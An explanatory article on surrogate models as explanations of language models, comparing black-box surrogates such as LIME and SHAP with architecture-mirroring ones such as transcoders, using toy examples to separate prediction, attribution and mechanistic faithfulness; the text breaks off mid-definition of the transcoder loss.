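# Architecture-mirroring and black-box surrogates as explanations of language models

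## What a surrogate explanation is and what it can be faithful to

A surrogate explanation of a neural network is a second, simpler model that people read instead of the network. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a network of several million weights. Nobody can tell from the weights why an applicant was rejected, but the bank can train a short decision tree to give the same decisions as the network, and anyone can read the tree. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a 2023 review by El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, dates the first method for turning a trained network into if-then rules, a similar kind of surrogate, to 1988.

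Today the network being explained is often a large language model, which produces text by predicting one small piece at a time. Some newer surrogates copy part of the model's internal layout as well as its answers, in the hope of showing readers how the model arrives at those answers. The main question about these surrogates is whether copying the layout does show this, or only makes them better at reproducing the answers.

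The target model is the network to be explained, and the surrogate is the readable model that stands in for it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) describes surrogates as interpretable models designed to copy another model's behaviour, and the interpretation comes from analysing the surrogate's own components. If a decision tree built to copy a bank's network splits on income first, that split is a property of the tree. We can infer something about the network from it only if the tree resembles the network in the right respect, and a surrogate can resemble its target in several respects.

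### The parts of a transformer

The target models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

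Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one through several attention heads that work in parallel, each retrieving its own kind of information. The MLP is a small feedforward network that processes each token's vector separately.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) put into words:

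state after a layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream, and later layers get all their input from it. To replace the MLP in layer 5 with a readable surrogate, a researcher therefore only has to supply the vector that the MLP would have added. The rest of the model can stay as it is.

After the last layer the model rescales the final vector, z, and takes its dot product with one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, raw scores for every possible next token, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question there is a convenient shortcut, which Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) use in *Surrogate Fidelity*. Write u(yes) and u(no) for the stored vectors of the two answer tokens. Each log-probability is a logit minus a constant that depends on the whole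 vocabulary. The constant is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one subtracts them:

log P(yes) − log P(no) = z · (u(yes) − u(no))

The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which an outsider can compute from two published log-probabilities. The right side is a projection of the model's last internal vector. The outsider can therefore learn about that vector, but only along one direction.

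A language model's internal state is everything it computes between the input tokens and the output logits, such as a vector in the residual stream, the output of an attention head, or the activation of a single neuron. An intervention replaces one of these values with a chosen one and runs the rest of the computation from there.

### Conventional and structured surrogates

Chen, Yin and Toni (2025), in *Latent Debate*, put the difference between the two families of surrogate into symbols. Write M for the target model and S for the surrogate. A conventional surrogate satisfies

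S(x) ≈ M(x)

for inputs x, and that is all anyone asks of it. A structured surrogate has to approximate two things. If the target's computation on x consists of some internal structure h(x) together with an output y(x), the surrogate returns a pair

S(x) = (ĥ(x), ŷ(x)), with ĥ(x) ≈ h(x) and ŷ(x) ≈ y(x).

A black-box surrogate is fitted only to the target's inputs and outputs. The bank's tree is an example, and so is LIME, which fits a simple model to the target's outputs around a single input. An architecture-mirroring surrogate has parts and connections that are meant to correspond to the target's. Some researchers swap a language model's MLP layers for readable substitutes and call the result a replacement model. Chen and colleagues turn the model's hidden states into a graph of arguments that support or attack one another.

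The condition on ŷ is simple to check, but the condition on ĥ is harder even to state because ĥ and h are often different kinds of object. For example, the nodes of an argument graph have strengths between −1 and 1, while the hidden states behind them are long vectors. Researchers have to define what counts as closeness between the two, and a loose definition can make almost any surrogate look structured.

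### What can match

The most obvious way to compare a surrogate with its target is prediction agreement, which is how often, or how closely, their outputs match. For a classifier, it can be the share of inputs on which both models give the same label; Chlenski and colleagues correlate the two models' log-odds across prompts. Prediction agreement differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with the truth. A surrogate with perfect prediction agreement repeats the target's mistakes, as it should, because it is meant to explain the target.

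Another kind of faithfulness is attribution agreement, which is how closely the two models agree on how much each part of the input changes the output. Chlenski and colleagues measure it by deleting one sentence or word from a prompt and recording how far the log-odds move. They repeat this for every segment in both models and correlate the two sets of changes. A web page on evaluating surrogates from the German research centre DFKI describes a cruder measure, the overlap between the two models' lists of most important features, and calls the property "internal fidelity". That name is too strong, because two models can depend on the same inputs to the same extent and still combine them by different steps.

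Third, a surrogate explanation can be faithful to the model's internal states. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate activations closely match the model's at each layer, on a given distribution of inputs. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) uses the same two terms.

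The most demanding comparison is between the effects of interventions. It tests mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the surrogate reaches its outputs by the same intermediate steps as the target, by checking whether matching internal changes have matching effects. The term in this sense comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). *Circuit Tracing* describes a surrogate built for a single prompt. Adding back the surrogate's leftover error makes it match the target's activations and logits exactly on that prompt, but the paper warns that the two may still use different mechanisms. It compares the surrogate to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

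Writers have used "faithfulness" or "fidelity" for all of these and for other things. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "attribution faithfulness" concerns the causal effects of components inside the model, so it differs from attribution agreement, which concerns the input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applies the word to a circuit, a small part of the model that preserves the model's performance on a task when researchers disable the rest. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), most treatments either define the word informally or reduce it to a particular test.

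The disagreement extends beyond terminology to measurement. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) study explanations that score or select parts of the input, and show that three standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of these, sufficiency, measures whether the model stays confident when it sees only the selected words. Another, comprehensiveness, measures whether its confidence falls when those words are deleted. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word is enough for the model to predict a bad rating, an explanation that selects only "dreadful" is perfect by sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incompletely specified requirement, and that each measure fills in the missing details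 with choices that need to be justified. That seems right for surrogates too, since "97% faithful" has no clear meaning unless the measure is specified.

### How much structure is shared

The claim that a surrogate "mirrors the architecture" is just as loose. At its weakest, it means that the surrogate and the target have the same graph shape, with the same number of layers, the same number of nodes in each layer, and the same wiring pattern. A somewhat stronger claim is that their components match, so that each part of the surrogate is paired with a named part of the target, such as the surrogate's fifth block with the target's fifth MLP. But these pairings are only labels, and they can be assigned without any evidence that the paired parts do the same thing.

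Matching activations requires paired components of the surrogate and the target to take the same values on the same inputs, or values related by a fixed translation. Matching causal roles further requires that setting both components to corresponding values has the same downstream effects. An engineer can use the surrogate to predict what would happen if she changed the target only if the causal roles match.

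A network with three binary inputs is enough to pull these apart. Let the target compute

h1 = x1 AND x2, h2 = x3, y = h1 OR h2.

Surrogate A is a rule list: if x3 is 1, output 1; otherwise, if x1 and x2 are both 1, output 1; otherwise output 0. It has no hidden nodes. Surrogate B has the target's layers, with two hidden nodes feeding one output:

h1 = x1 OR x3, h2 = x2 OR x3, y = h1 AND h2.

By the distributive law, (x1 OR x3) AND (x2 OR x3) is the same function as (x1 AND x2) OR x3, so all three models agree on all eight inputs. The last two columns give the output with h1 forced to 0.

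| x1 x2 x3 | Target h1, h2 | B h1, h2 | y in all three | Target y, h1 set to 0 | B y, h1 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

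With h1 set to 0, the target still outputs 1 whenever x3 is 1, because h2 alone is enough, but B always outputs 0. They therefore disagree on the four inputs where x3 = 1. Pairing B's h2 with the target's h1 instead does not help, because B needs both of its hidden nodes to output 1 and the target needs only one. B therefore has the same architecture as the target but a different mechanism. It is arguably a worse guide than A, because the rule list makes no prediction about what happens when h1 is set to 0, while B makes one that is wrong on half the inputs.

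Checking whether attributions agree would not have revealed this, because attributions computed by changing the inputs depend only on the input-output table, and the three tables are identical. Nobody can try every prompt on a language model, so two models that match on a sample of prompts may well give different outputs once someone deletes a sentence from a prompt. Attributions do add information in that case, but they still cannot distinguish mechanisms that compute the same function.

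Comparing activations does expose B, whose h1 equals the target's on only four of the eight inputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) points out that different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list, and suggests that forcing two of them to match their memory after every step would probably force them to be the same algorithm. That is plausible, but two networks can match in every activation and still compute the output differently. Suppose the target has two inputs, with h1 = x1 AND x2, h2 = x1 OR x2 and y = h1, and the surrogate has the same hidden nodes but y = h1 AND h2. Their outputs match on every input because h1 is never 1 while h2 is 0. If h2 is set to 0 on the input (1, 1), the target still outputs 1 because it ignores h2, but the surrogate outputs 0.

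That test may be unfair, because no input could have put the network in that state. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* addresses this kind of concern in its definition of faithfulness, which allows only interventions that produce states the model encountered or was prepared for in training. Under a similar rule, the two small networks would count as having the same mechanism. Surrogate B would still fail, because all four combinations of h1 and h2 occur on ordinary inputs in both the target and B. Forcing h1 to 0 therefore gives the output node only combinations it already receives.

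The difference between a state that exists and a state that matters causes practical problems in real models. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property, such as part of speech, from a model's hidden states. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Elazar and colleagues that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with how much the property matters to the model's task. A surrogate built from whatever one can read out of hidden states has the same problem. A surrogate can also end up like B without hand-made logic. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a Boolean toy model in which a popular kind of architecture-mirroring surrogate matches the behaviour but rewrites a chain of steps as a sum of single steps.

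### The same distinction in 1995

Researchers who extracted rules from small networks drew a version of this distinction long before language models. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated extraction as a learning problem in which an algorithm queries the network as often as needed and learns rules from its outputs. Their *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995) did the same with decision trees and reported each tree's "fidelity" to its network.

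In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle classified rule-extraction methods by five criteria. One was translucency, or how much a method uses the network's internals. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its inputs and outputs. Decompositional methods extract rules for each hidden and output unit, usually assuming that a unit is either on or off, then merge them into rules for the whole network. Eclectic methods examine the units but extract input-output rules directly. Today's black-box surrogates descend from the pedagogical methods, and architecture-mirroring surrogates descend from the decompositional ones.

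The merging step deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because only the unmerged rules contain what a decompositional method learned about the hidden units. Applying such a method to the three-input target yields one rule each for h1, h2 and y. Substituting the rules for h1 and h2 into the rule for y gives "1 if x1 and x2, or if x3". This is Surrogate A, which a pedagogical method could have found without examining the network's hidden units. Substituting the rules for B's hidden units into its output rule and simplifying also gives A.

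The taxonomy did have a criterion for rule quality. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, it covered accuracy against the true labels, fidelity to the network's predictions, consistency across training runs, and comprehensibility, which mostly means size. None of these measures whether a rule for a hidden unit matches what the unit does. A decompositional method that returned B's rules to explain the target would have scored 100% on fidelity.

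## Surrogates fitted to inputs and outputs: local linear models, trees and rules

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), probably the best-known black-box surrogate, uses the pedagogical approach of the 1990s almost unchanged, in that it uses the target model only to label inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier. LIME fits a linear model to the target's behaviour around a single input instead of trying to copy the whole target, because a function too complicated to summarise everywhere may still be nearly linear over a short distance.

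### How LIME explains one prediction

Suppose the target labels reviews as positive or negative. LIME represents a review x as a vector with a 1 for each distinct word, and changing an entry to 0 deletes that word. The procedure has four steps.

1. Delete words at random to produce many shortened versions of the review. Call each version z and its vector of ones and zeros z′.
2. Run the target on every version and record f(z), the probability it assigns to "positive".
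3. Give each version a weight, which is larger for versions closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model g to the weighted samples, using at most K words.

In symbols, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the samples. D is a distance (cosine distance for text), and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as versions get shorter. Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. An exact search for the best K words would take too long, so LIME chooses them with the lasso, a regression method that pushes small coefficients to zero. It then refits the coefficients of the chosen words by least squares.

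Take the hotel review "Quiet, not bad", and suppose the target computes

f = 0.5 + 0.1·quiet − 0.4·bad + 0.6·(not × bad)

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not. Three words have only eight versions, so there is no need to sample. The table uses σ = 0.5, K = 2, a constant term in g, and a distance of 1 for the empty review.

| Words kept | Target f | Weight π | LIME's g |
|---|---|---|---|
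| quiet, not, bad | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| quiet, not | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| quiet, bad | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| not, bad | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| quiet | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| not | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| (none) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The fitted surrogate is g = 0.19 + 0.13·quiet + 0.41·not. In the classifier, "not" has no effect by itself, while "bad" by itself lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1. A reader of the surrogate would instead conclude that "not" is strongly positive and "bad" hardly matters. Allowing a third word does not help, because "bad" then gets a coefficient of only 0.01. "Bad" lowers the probability by 0.4 when "not" is absent and raises it by 0.2 when "not" is present, and the linear fit averages the two effects to almost nothing.

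No other choice of coefficients would work either. For any linear g, the values for "not bad" and the empty review must have the same sum as the values for "not" and "bad". The target's sums are 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 and 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so g must be wrong by at least 0.15 on at least one of the four. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a target may be too non-linear for any linear explanation to be faithful, even close to the input. They suggest reporting how well g fits the samples. Here the weighted R², the share of the variation in f that g accounts for, is about 0.69. A careful user might see from this that something is missing, but could not tell that it is the negation.

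*bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) separates local surrogates into three parts that a designer can change independently: the readable representation of the input, the sampling method, and the model that provides the explanation. A decision tree can therefore replace the linear model. For the hotel review, a tree that splits on "bad" and then on "not" needs only three leaves, with values 0.55, 0.15 and 0.75, to stay within 0.05 of the target on all eight versions.

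### SHAP and the choice of weights

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, also explains a prediction as a sum of one number per word, but the numbers are Shapley values from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the change in the output when that word is added, averaged over every order in which the words can be added one at a time. In the hotel review, "bad" changes the output by −0.4 in the half of the orders where it comes before "not", and by +0.2 in the other half, so its value is −0.1. The value of "not" is the average of 0 and 0.6, or 0.3, and "quiet" gets 0.1. The three values add up to 0.3, the difference between the outputs for the full review (0.8) and the empty one (0.5).

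Regression also gives the Shapley values if the linear model must match the target exactly on the full and the empty review, and the versions in between have particular weights. SHAP is therefore also a linear surrogate and has the same limitation. It predicts 0.4 for "bad" alone, but the target outputs 0.1.

Sokol and colleagues note that LIME can serve as a fast approximation of SHAP, but in this example LIME drops "bad" while SHAP counts it as evidence against a positive label. Both methods use the same eight outputs from the target, so the disagreement comes entirely from the weighting, and neither result is a fact about how the target handles the word.

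LIME can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. In one post, LIME identified "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as the important words. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which its accuracy concealed. LIME could reveal this without access to the classifier's internals because the problem was which words the classifier depended on.

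### When LIME's weights do reflect something inside the target

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, prove that when the model being explained is linear, LIME's coefficients converge to values proportional to the gradient, so LIME finds the features that matter. They also show that a poor choice of parameters can make LIME miss an important feature. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives an explicit formula for the coefficients on text.

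The result closest to a language model comes from *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which analyses a simple attention-based classifier. LIME's coefficients for this classifier are approximately an affine transformation (a rescaling plus a shift) of the attention weights, so LIME recovers something close to an internal quantity using only the model's inputs and outputs. This can't be relied on in general, because the theorem assumes the architecture. Without that assumption, the same coefficients would also fit a model with no attention. Gradient-based explanations of the same classifier differ considerably from LIME's, although they also correctly describe how its output responds to its input.

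### Explaining longer prompts

A model that writes text has no single class probability for LIME to fit, and deleting individual words from a long prompt produces very many versions. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) adapts LIME by deleting whole sentences from the prompt, running the target model again, and measuring how much of a chosen output sentence is lost. The paper uses this version as a baseline for its own method, which trains a network on the target model's prompts and responses and then selects influential prompt sentences in one pass.

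One of their tests asks models to write short biographies from a list of facts. For each method they compare how much of a chosen output sentence survives when the target sees only the selected facts with how much survives when those facts are missing. The difference is the faithfulness gap, and larger is better. They measure survival by whether the new text entails the old sentence, by similarity of meaning, and by the likelihood of the old sentence. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, the gaps were:

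| Method | Entailment | Similarity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Rezaee and colleagues' method | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama's own ranking of the facts | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

LIME beats the newer method on all three measures. Its disadvantage is cost, because it needed 1,000 queries per prompt, while the new method needs 20,000 queries for training and none afterwards. (Another way to save money is to explain a cheaper model in the expensive one's place.)

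String matching looks for facts whose wording resembles the output sentence and does not model Llama at all, but it has by far the largest gap on likelihood and a positive gap on the other two measures. The task makes this easy, since a sentence about someone's birthplace almost certainly depends on the fact that gives the birthplace. A high score here shows that a method found the relevant input, but a method can do that without capturing anything about the target model.

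### Linear surrogates over the model's stated reasons

Like LIME, LAMP (Local Attribution Mapping Probe) fits a linear model, but its inputs are the importance weights a language model gives to the factors it lists for its answer. In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to classify a text, report a probability, and list the factors behind its answer with a numerical importance for each. They repeat the request and have the model merge the listed factors into five. Then they make small random changes to the weights, give the changed weights back to the model, and ask for a new probability. The surrogate is a linear regression that predicts the probabilities from the weights.

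How large should the changes be? LIME has the same problem in choosing σ, and the LAMP paper gives a helpful formula for the expected squared error when the changes are at most δ:

error(δ) ≈ ‖H‖²δ⁴/36 + s²/(nδᵈ)

The error is lowest when the neighbourhood's radius δ satisfies δ⁴⁺ᵈ = 9ds²/(n‖H‖²), where H measures the curvature of the target's response, s² is the noise in its answers, n is the number of samples and d is the number of factors. If δ is too large, the neighbourhood covers a region where the response bends, and if it is too small, there is too little signal above the noise. The best radius is therefore smaller when the response is more curved. Discarding samples beyond that radius improved the fit in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

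The fit was still modest. Across four models and three tasks (film reviews, prompts that only look harmful, and hateful text), R² ranged from 0.16 to 0.42. The surrogates did better in a second test, in which a model rewrote each text to shift the emphasis of its factors and the surrogate had to predict the target's new probability. These are the mean squared errors on film reviews:

| Target | LAMP | SHAP | LIME | Always predict 0.5 |
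|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.361 | 0.173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.721 | 0.228 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.572 | 0.116 |
| Mistral Large | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.617 | 0.167 |

SHAP did about as well as LAMP here, but LAMP was clearly better on the prompts that only look harmful. The LIME baseline had very large errors, but it differed from the original method. It used 50 samples and fitted ordinary least squares to every word, without first selecting K words. For a 200-word review, that means estimating 200 coefficients from 50 samples. LAMP also had an advantage at test time, because its input was a fresh set of importance weights that the target generated for the rewritten text.

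LAMP measures whether a language model's reported probabilities change consistently with its reported reasons. The paper warns against using the linear model to explain underlying mechanisms. The linear model's factors are phrases that the language model produced when asked, and the procedure does not check whether the language model used them when it first classified the text.

### Global surrogates and what 90% agreement means

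Fitting a global surrogate means minimising the average loss between f(x) and g(x) over a whole distribution of inputs instead of over variations on one sentence. To distil a decision tree, one collects the target's answers on many inputs, then grows the tree by repeatedly choosing the question that best separates them. A rule list arranges its conditions in a single chain rather than a branching tree.

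Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* describes a tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest, a model that combines many trees, for predicting diabetes risk. The extracted tree performed worse than the forest but better than other simple models, and people could use it to answer questions about which patients were at high risk. Two of Páez's other examples, a rule list for stroke risk and a checklist for bail decisions, were fitted directly to data about patients and defendants, so they are alternatives to a black box and not strictly surrogates for one.

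Trees over individual words get unwieldy for long texts. ProtoSurE, from *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026), uses whole sentences instead. A separate text encoder turns each input sentence into a vector, which is compared with learned prototypes, each labelled with a typical sentence from the training data. In a worked example, "The room was spotless and the bed was extremely comfortable" has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype whose weight for the positive class is 0.95, so the sentence adds 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45, for a total of 2.02 against 0.45 for the negative class.

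ProtoSurE learns these weights from the target's answers, and 128 examples were enough to reach 96.5% agreement with Llama-3.1-8B on hotel reviews. Agreement averaged 89.6% across the open models and four datasets, but was 70.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on topic labels. The method is not quite black-box, because training for the open models also used token-importance scores that Wei and colleagues computed from gradients inside the target. Including these scores raised average agreement with Llama-3.1-8B from 91.1% to 91.9%.

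ProtoSurE generally ranks above SHAP and three other attribution methods on the paper's seven measures. For GPT-4o-mini, the differences are sometimes too small to matter. For example, ProtoSurE's comprehensiveness, the loss of confidence when the selected sentences are removed, is 0.005, compared with 0.004 for the model's own explanation.

Wei and colleagues describe the explanations as faithful to the target's internal reasoning, which goes well beyond this evidence. They tried five encoders, and average agreement with the target varied only between 88.8% and 89.5%. The encoders represent sentences in different ways, and at most one of those ways could be the target's. Since all five reproduce the target's answers about equally well, agreement cannot show which encoder resembles the target, or whether any does.

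A surrogate can also agree closely with a model because the task is easy. In the LAMP experiments, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each classified 96% of film reviews correctly. With only two possible labels, they must have agreed on at least 92% of the reviews, because they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. That agreement does not make either model an explanation of the other. A surrogate's agreement figure is much more informative alongside the figure for an unrelated, equally accurate model, so it would help if papers on surrogates reported both.

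### Predicting the next token from counts

Classification has a handful of possible answers, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tries to match those choices with rules based on n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. Each rule turns the recent context into a pattern by keeping a token, dropping it, or replacing it with a wildcard that matches anything. The rule's probability for a next token t is a ratio of counts in the training data:

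P(t) = (times the pattern is followed by t) / (times the pattern is followed by any token)

In one story, the context ended with "Roxy loved to". The best-matching rule used the pattern "full stop, any token, loved, to". Both this rule and the transformer gave "play" as the most likely next word, although the story continued with "climb".

The main target was a transformer with 160 million parameters that Nguyen trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Nguyen measured how often the closest rule and the transformer had the same most likely token, over about 22,000 tokens from 100 new stories. They agreed 78% of the time with rules that use up to seven tokens of context, or 79% with a different measure of closeness. Agreement was 68% for a larger model trained on Wikipedia.

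These figures need some care because, for every token, Nguyen compares the predictions of all 378 rules with the transformer's output and keeps the closest. This selection requires the transformer's output, so the method cannot be used to predict that output. The paper also includes a rule that doesn't need the transformer's output, called backoff, which always uses the longest recent sequence that occurs in the training data. Its predictions agree with the transformer's 56.7% of the time.

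Choosing the best rule in hindsight, from those that keep only an unbroken run of recent tokens, gives 65.6%. Backoff uses the same counts but selects a rule without seeing the answer, so hindsight adds about nine percentage points. The remaining twelve or so points come from adding rules that skip tokens or use wildcards. These rules may capture something real about the transformer, but they also give the search many more chances to find a match.

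Nguyen states that the rules describe the transformer's predictions but do not explain them. An explanation would have to state in advance which rule applies and why. When five transformers trained on the same data in different orders gave similar predictions for a context, some simple rule was usually close to those predictions, even for rare contexts. Agreement between the transformers therefore partly meets the requirement, because it helps to predict when a rule will work, though not which one.

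It also does not follow that transformers look up anything like these counts. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) cites a proof that a transformer can represent any n-gram model, but points out that a transformer need not rely on the statistics it can represent. In its experiments, transformers learned n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities less well than simple counting methods did.

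### High agreement without the network's advantage

Even when a surrogate matches its target closely, the small remaining difference may contain the behavior that made the target worth explaining. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows this with small networks that predict a number from tabular data. For each dataset, Eshbaugh trains a network, a linear model on the same data, and a linear surrogate that imitates the network. He then compares the R² between the surrogate and the network, which is a form of prediction agreement, with the R² between each model and the true values.

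On medical insurance costs, the surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions. Against the true costs, R² was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for the ordinary linear model and 0.67 for the surrogate. The surrogate therefore accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's output but kept none of the network's advantage in accuracy over the linear model.

Part of this result follows from the choice of surrogate. No linear surrogate can beat the best linear model of the data, whatever it imitates, so the step from 0.78 to 0.87 was out of reach from the start. The surprising part is the drop from 0.78 to 0.67. Suppose all the fits minimise squared error on the same data. Write y for the true values, f for the network, and P for the operation that takes the best linear approximation of a function. The ordinary linear model is P(y) and the surrogate is P(f), so the difference between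 them is

P(y) − P(f) = P(y − f)

which is the linear part of the network's own errors. If those errors had no linear trend, the two linear models would be identical. The low score therefore suggests that this network had a simple bias that more training might have removed, or that the training and test data differed. It is not a cost that every surrogate has to pay.

Another experiment, on Californian house prices, shows that a surrogate can keep matching a network while their relative accuracy changes. Eshbaugh trained the models on districts with middle incomes and tested them on the richest tenth. The surrogate matched the network about as well on the richest districts as on the middle-income ones, with an R² near 0.65 in both cases. But it was clearly less accurate than the network on the middle-income districts and more accurate on the richest, because the network's predictions had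 become worse. A user therefore cannot learn why a network succeeds or fails from a surrogate chosen for agreement alone. These experiments used networks with at most two hidden layers, so it remains unknown whether a language model's advantage over simpler models disappears in the same way.

### Rudin's objection and the toy-model reply

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument against the whole approach. If a readable surrogate matched its target perfectly, people could use the surrogate instead of the target. Any surrogate that people need as an explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. Rudin argues that if a surrogate disagrees with its target 10% of the time, people should trust neither the explanation nor the model.

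The step about the 10% is weaker than it looks, because anyone can find the surrogate's wrong answers by running it and the target on the same cases. Rudin has a much better argument about cases where the surrogate gives the same answer as the target for a different reason, which are harder to find.

COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that the tool depended on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a surrogate that uses race could reproduce quite well the scores of a model that uses only age and criminal history. Race would then appear to be the reason for a defendant's score, even if COMPAS never used it. She proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions"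 instead of explanations.

Her main recommendation is to use readable models from the beginning. This is practical for predicting re-arrest, because a list of three rules based on age and past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS. No short list of rules can write an essay or translate a letter, so language models still need explanations, and her point about terminology still applies to them.

Some philosophers hold that surrogates can be useful even though they are false in places. Scientists, for example, learn from models of gases whose molecules have no size. Will Fleisher argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that explanation methods can likewise give understanding as idealisations. Páez also compares simple trees and rule lists to the toy models of science, but doubts that they are idealisations of either familiar kind. Physicists often use the first kind, simplifying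 a problem until they have the means to solve the full version, but restoring all of a surrogate's missing detail would just reproduce the target. The second kind keeps only the true causes, but Páez argues that surrogates don't fit this description because equally accurate ones can use different features.

Páez treats a surrogate as a tool that gives understanding if it helps people use the target model and change its decisions. This understanding is "at the computational level", the neuroscientist David Marr's term for what a system computes rather than the steps it takes. The defence is sensible, and it gives up any claim about mechanism. It also requires the surrogate to do more than match the target's predictions. If a surrogate for a bank's model shows that a higher income would reverse a rejection, then raising the income in the application has to reverse the target's decision too.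 The race-based surrogate for COMPAS might well fail this test, because if COMPAS does not use race, changing a defendant's recorded race would not change the score.

Surrogates do have a ground truth, contrary to what Páez says, because the target model performs a definite computation that anyone with the weights can intervene on. When two trees match a model's answers equally well but use different features, at least one may misidentify the features the model uses, and experiments on the model could show which. But LIME, SHAP and distilled trees cannot be tested for mechanistic faithfulness, because they have no parts that correspond to the target's intermediate values.

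## Surrogates built by replacing a model's parts

LIME and distilled trees treat a whole language model as one black box. Another approach is to replace the model's components one at a time with readable substitutes. Each substitute is still a black-box surrogate, because researchers fit it only to the component's inputs and outputs. The finished surrogate has the same connections between components as the model, but the fitting does not test whether each substitute works internally like the component it replaced.

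### Transcoders

Most of this work replaces MLP layers. A single MLP neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so people learn little by reading the neurons one at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, approximate the MLP with a transcoder, a much wider layer in which only a few units are active on any token. These units are its features, and people can often give a feature a meaning. For an MLP input x, the transcoder computes

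a = ReLU(E·x + b), ŷ = D·a + c

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a lists how active each feature is. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of E), which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector (a column of D), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

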